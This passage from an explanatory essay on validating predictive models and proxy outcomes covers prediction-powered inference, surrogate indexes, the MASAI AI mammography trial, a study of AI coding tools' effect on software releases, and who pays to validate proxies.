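*PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out that bad predictions can make the original method less precise than using the checked cases alone. The remedy is to multiply every prediction by a number λ, which sets how much the predictions count. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.30 + (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.31) = 0.245. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to automatic scores that stand in for human ratings. It notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ never makes the estimate less precise than using the checked cases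 alone.

### Which cases to check

The basic method requires the checked cases to come from the same population as the rest. Suppose the 200 examined patients all attend one city hospital, where the model's predictions are 0.06 too high on average. Across the whole population, they are 0.02 too low. The true average is then 0.32, outside the interval of 0.185 to 0.295. Examining more patients at that hospital would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

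Checking is even less reliable when the outcome itself affects which cases people check, for example if the sickest patients are too ill to attend. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that every method tested was biased in this situation, including the ordinary one that ignores predictions. With data on house prices, it also found that confidence intervals were too narrow when researchers trained and checked the model on the same cases. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training cases, so the correction based on those errors is too small. Researchers with few checked cases can train on some of them, measure the errors on the others, and then swap the two parts. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) shows that this is consistently more precise than permanently setting aside some cases for training.

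The checks must also measure the end goal. Comparing a model trained on recorded diagnoses with more recorded diagnoses would leave nothing to correct.

Correcting a model's average prediction doesn't improve how it ranks people. In the example of the two groups with the same risk but different recording rates, researchers could use a random sample of proper examinations to correct the average from 6% to about 10%, but the clinic would still invite only the first group. To find this problem, they would have to calculate the error separately for each group, with enough checked cases in each.

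### Estimating a long-term effect from early measurements

Sometimes the real outcome is years away, so nobody has it for any of the people in an experiment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early measurements to estimate the treatment's effect on the later outcome. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from the experiment and records each person's treatment status and early measurements. The second records the early measurements and long-term outcomes of other people, and it doesn't need to include the treatment.

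Researchers use the second data set to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements. They then apply it to everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people. Suppose that in school records, graduation rates are 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 percentage points.

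This estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- The treated and untreated people are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- Among people with the same early measurements and background, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome. This is the last of Prentice's criteria for a surrogate.
- The early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets.

The two data sets can't show whether these assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

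Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program for welfare recipients in California. The program's long-term results were already known. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). Athey and colleagues set this result aside and tried to reproduce it from Riverside's early data and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

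| Early data used | Surrogate index | Assuming the early effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an estimate close to the true effect seven and a half years before that effect could be measured. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice as large as the true effect, because the program's benefit faded. But one quarter of data was far too little, and the researchers could tell that six were enough only because they already knew the true effect.

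The researchers had the full data, so they could also test the assumptions. After six quarters, the program made almost no further difference to people with the same early measurements. The third assumption failed, because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same measurements and background. The estimate was still good, possibly because this gap was similar for treated and untreated people and so canceled out when the researchers compared them.

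A surrogate index can be badly wrong when the treatment affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of a website that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. A misleading advertisement attracts many clicks but doesn't make anyone more interested in the product, so the index predicts sales that don't happen. Adding the time that visitors spend on the site would reduce the error. Similarly, smaller classes may improve social skills that tests don't measure. If this raised graduation by another 2 percentage points, the true effect would be 5.8 points instead of the estimated 3.8. If researchers can argue that any such separate effect is at most 2 points, they can conclude that the estimate is off by no more than that, as long as the other assumptions hold.

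Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indexes that have matched the long-term results of several experiments. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, an index's success with one job training program is weak evidence that it will work for a different kind of program.

### Validating the process as well as the model

A model can predict the right outcome accurately without improving any decision. In their perspective article, Bender and colleagues therefore distinguish validating a model from validating the process that uses it. Shaywitz, a co-author, explains that two models with nearly the same overall performance can behave very differently in use.

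Suppose a library of 1,000 compounds contains 20 good ones. One model puts 5 of the good compounds in its top ten and scatters the other 15 at random over the remaining places. Another spreads all 20 evenly over the top 750 places. The chance that a good compound outranks a bad one (the AUROC) is about 0.62 for the first model and 0.63 for the second. A laboratory that can test only ten compounds should use the first model, because the second model's top ten will usually contain no good compounds. The second model is better for discarding the bottom quarter of the library, because it would lose none of the good compounds and the first would lose about four.

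To validate the process, a company has to find out whether the model changes which experiments its teams run, which compounds they pursue and which weak projects they stop, and whether those changes lead to better results. If a team would have made the same choice without the model in nine projects out of ten, even a perfect model can help in only one. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, treats a management committee as a test with its own predictive validity. If the members are careless or biased, that validity can be far lower than their information would allow. Shaywitz quotes a rule for medical AI from Azad, Krumholz and Saria, "study form = use form", meaning that researchers should test a tool with the users, information and constraints it will have in practice.

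### Cancers found and cancers missed

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening in this way. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI-supported screening, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find suspicious areas. The investigators randomly assigned women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening.

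ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in early results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The investigators therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. If screening catches more of the dangerous cancers, fewer should appear between screenings.

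Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% was just under that margin. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

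Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. This partly repeats the earlier finding, because detecting more cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet show how many were of each kind.

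ICT&health's claim that AI leads to fewer aggressive cancers goes beyond the evidence. The trial found 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive. Still, the trial supports using this system in similar programs, because it greatly reduced radiologists' work without more false alarms or a large rise in missed cancers. We don't yet know whether the system saves lives, because interval cancers are only a proxy for that.

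### More code but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at successive steps of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, since many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

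| Measure of output | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company would report a 180% gain from these tools if it counted commits, but a 30% gain if it counted releases. Use of the software is even closer to the end goal than releases are. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any marketplace.

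Demirer and colleagues think that people at the later steps hold back the gains, because they still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. If the two count equally at the start, this corresponds to

output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

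where c is the amount of code, h is human effort, and both start at 1. Raising c to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. With c at 2.8, adding just 10% more human effort brings the increase to 36%.

The study was not a randomized experiment, although developers who adopted AI and those who didn't had followed similar trends beforehand. It covers mainly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. It has little information about quality, so releases may have improved without counting for more. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The additional code may therefore still have value, but the results show how far a measure from an early step can overstate the gain at a later one.

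### Who pays for the real outcomes

The MASAI trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result was published in January 2026. When a trial takes this long, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. This is one reason to want a validated proxy, but validating one also requires waiting for real outcomes.

A validated proxy can be very valuable. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the correlation between all the evidence before human trials and benefit to patients from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials. In their comparison of antibiotic searches, researchers who tested a few hundred compounds in living animals around the 1930s had more success than companies that tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins around 2000. Similarly, developing drugs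 that act directly on the hepatitis C virus was impractical until researchers found a way to make its genetic material multiply in cell cultures.

However, as Scannell argues, the company that pays for such work may not get its money back, because competitors can use the better test too. Suppose validating a proxy costs $50 million and would save each of ten companies $20 million. The industry would gain $150 million, but a company that paid alone would lose $30 million. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $5 million and gain $15 million. Each would gain even more by letting the other nine pay, so an agreement to share the cost may fail. A public funder or a disease foundation avoids this problem because it doesn't need to earn the money back from sales.

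A company could keep its validated test secret, but its competitors might then pay to repeat the work. A proxy is most valuable as a measurement that regulators accept in place of the real outcome, but they have to see the evidence, so secrecy rules out that use. Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at Merck, recalls that even the company's own teams needed a lot of evidence before they would stop a project based on one, and says regulators demand far more.

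Shaywitz and his co-authors recommend showing that a laboratory measurement predicts results in patients before paying to collect it on a large scale. Joint projects could do this by pooling data from trials companies have already completed. Getting the data was the slowest part of validating bone density in this way, so requiring companies to share such data could help a lot with little new funding.

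Scannell and colleagues argue that when people know very little about how well a test works, a small amount of evidence can improve their decisions a lot. They suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that experts can answer separately, such as whether the animals in a test have the same disease as patients.

### An order of checks

Someone judging a model can start with the checks that need only documents and existing data, and leave the slow and expensive ones for last. If the model fails an early check, the rest are often unnecessary.

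| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| What does the model predict, and what still has to happen before anyone benefits? | The exact definition of the label, and a list of the remaining steps with the share of cases that fail at each |
| Does the label match the end goal for everyone? | A closer measure of the goal on a random sample, with similar results for different groups that have the same score |
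| Did past decisions shape the recorded outcomes? | Outcomes from cases decided at random, or a range of estimates that supports the same decision throughout |
| Does the model work on the kinds of cases it will meet? | Good results on whole groups held out of training, and a clear lead over a baseline that ignores the important input |
| Does changing the proxy change the outcome? | Randomized trials that measured both, with treatments that work in the same way as the new one |
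| Are the highest-scoring options really good? | A slower, better measurement of those options that nobody used for training or selection |
| Does using the model improve results? | A comparison of the same work with and without the model, preferably randomized, on an outcome close to the end goal |

An insurer that only wants to forecast next year's bills can skip most of these checks, but a hospital that uses the same model to choose patients for extra care needs to know whether the label matches how ill patients are and whether the extra care helps those chosen.

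A good result on the last check can make up for gaps in the earlier ones. If a large randomized trial showed that patients lived longer when doctors used a model, a hospital with similar patients could reasonably adopt it even if nobody understood what the model had learned. The hospital would need new evidence if the developer retrained the model, if its patients were different from those in the trial, or if its doctors used the scores differently.
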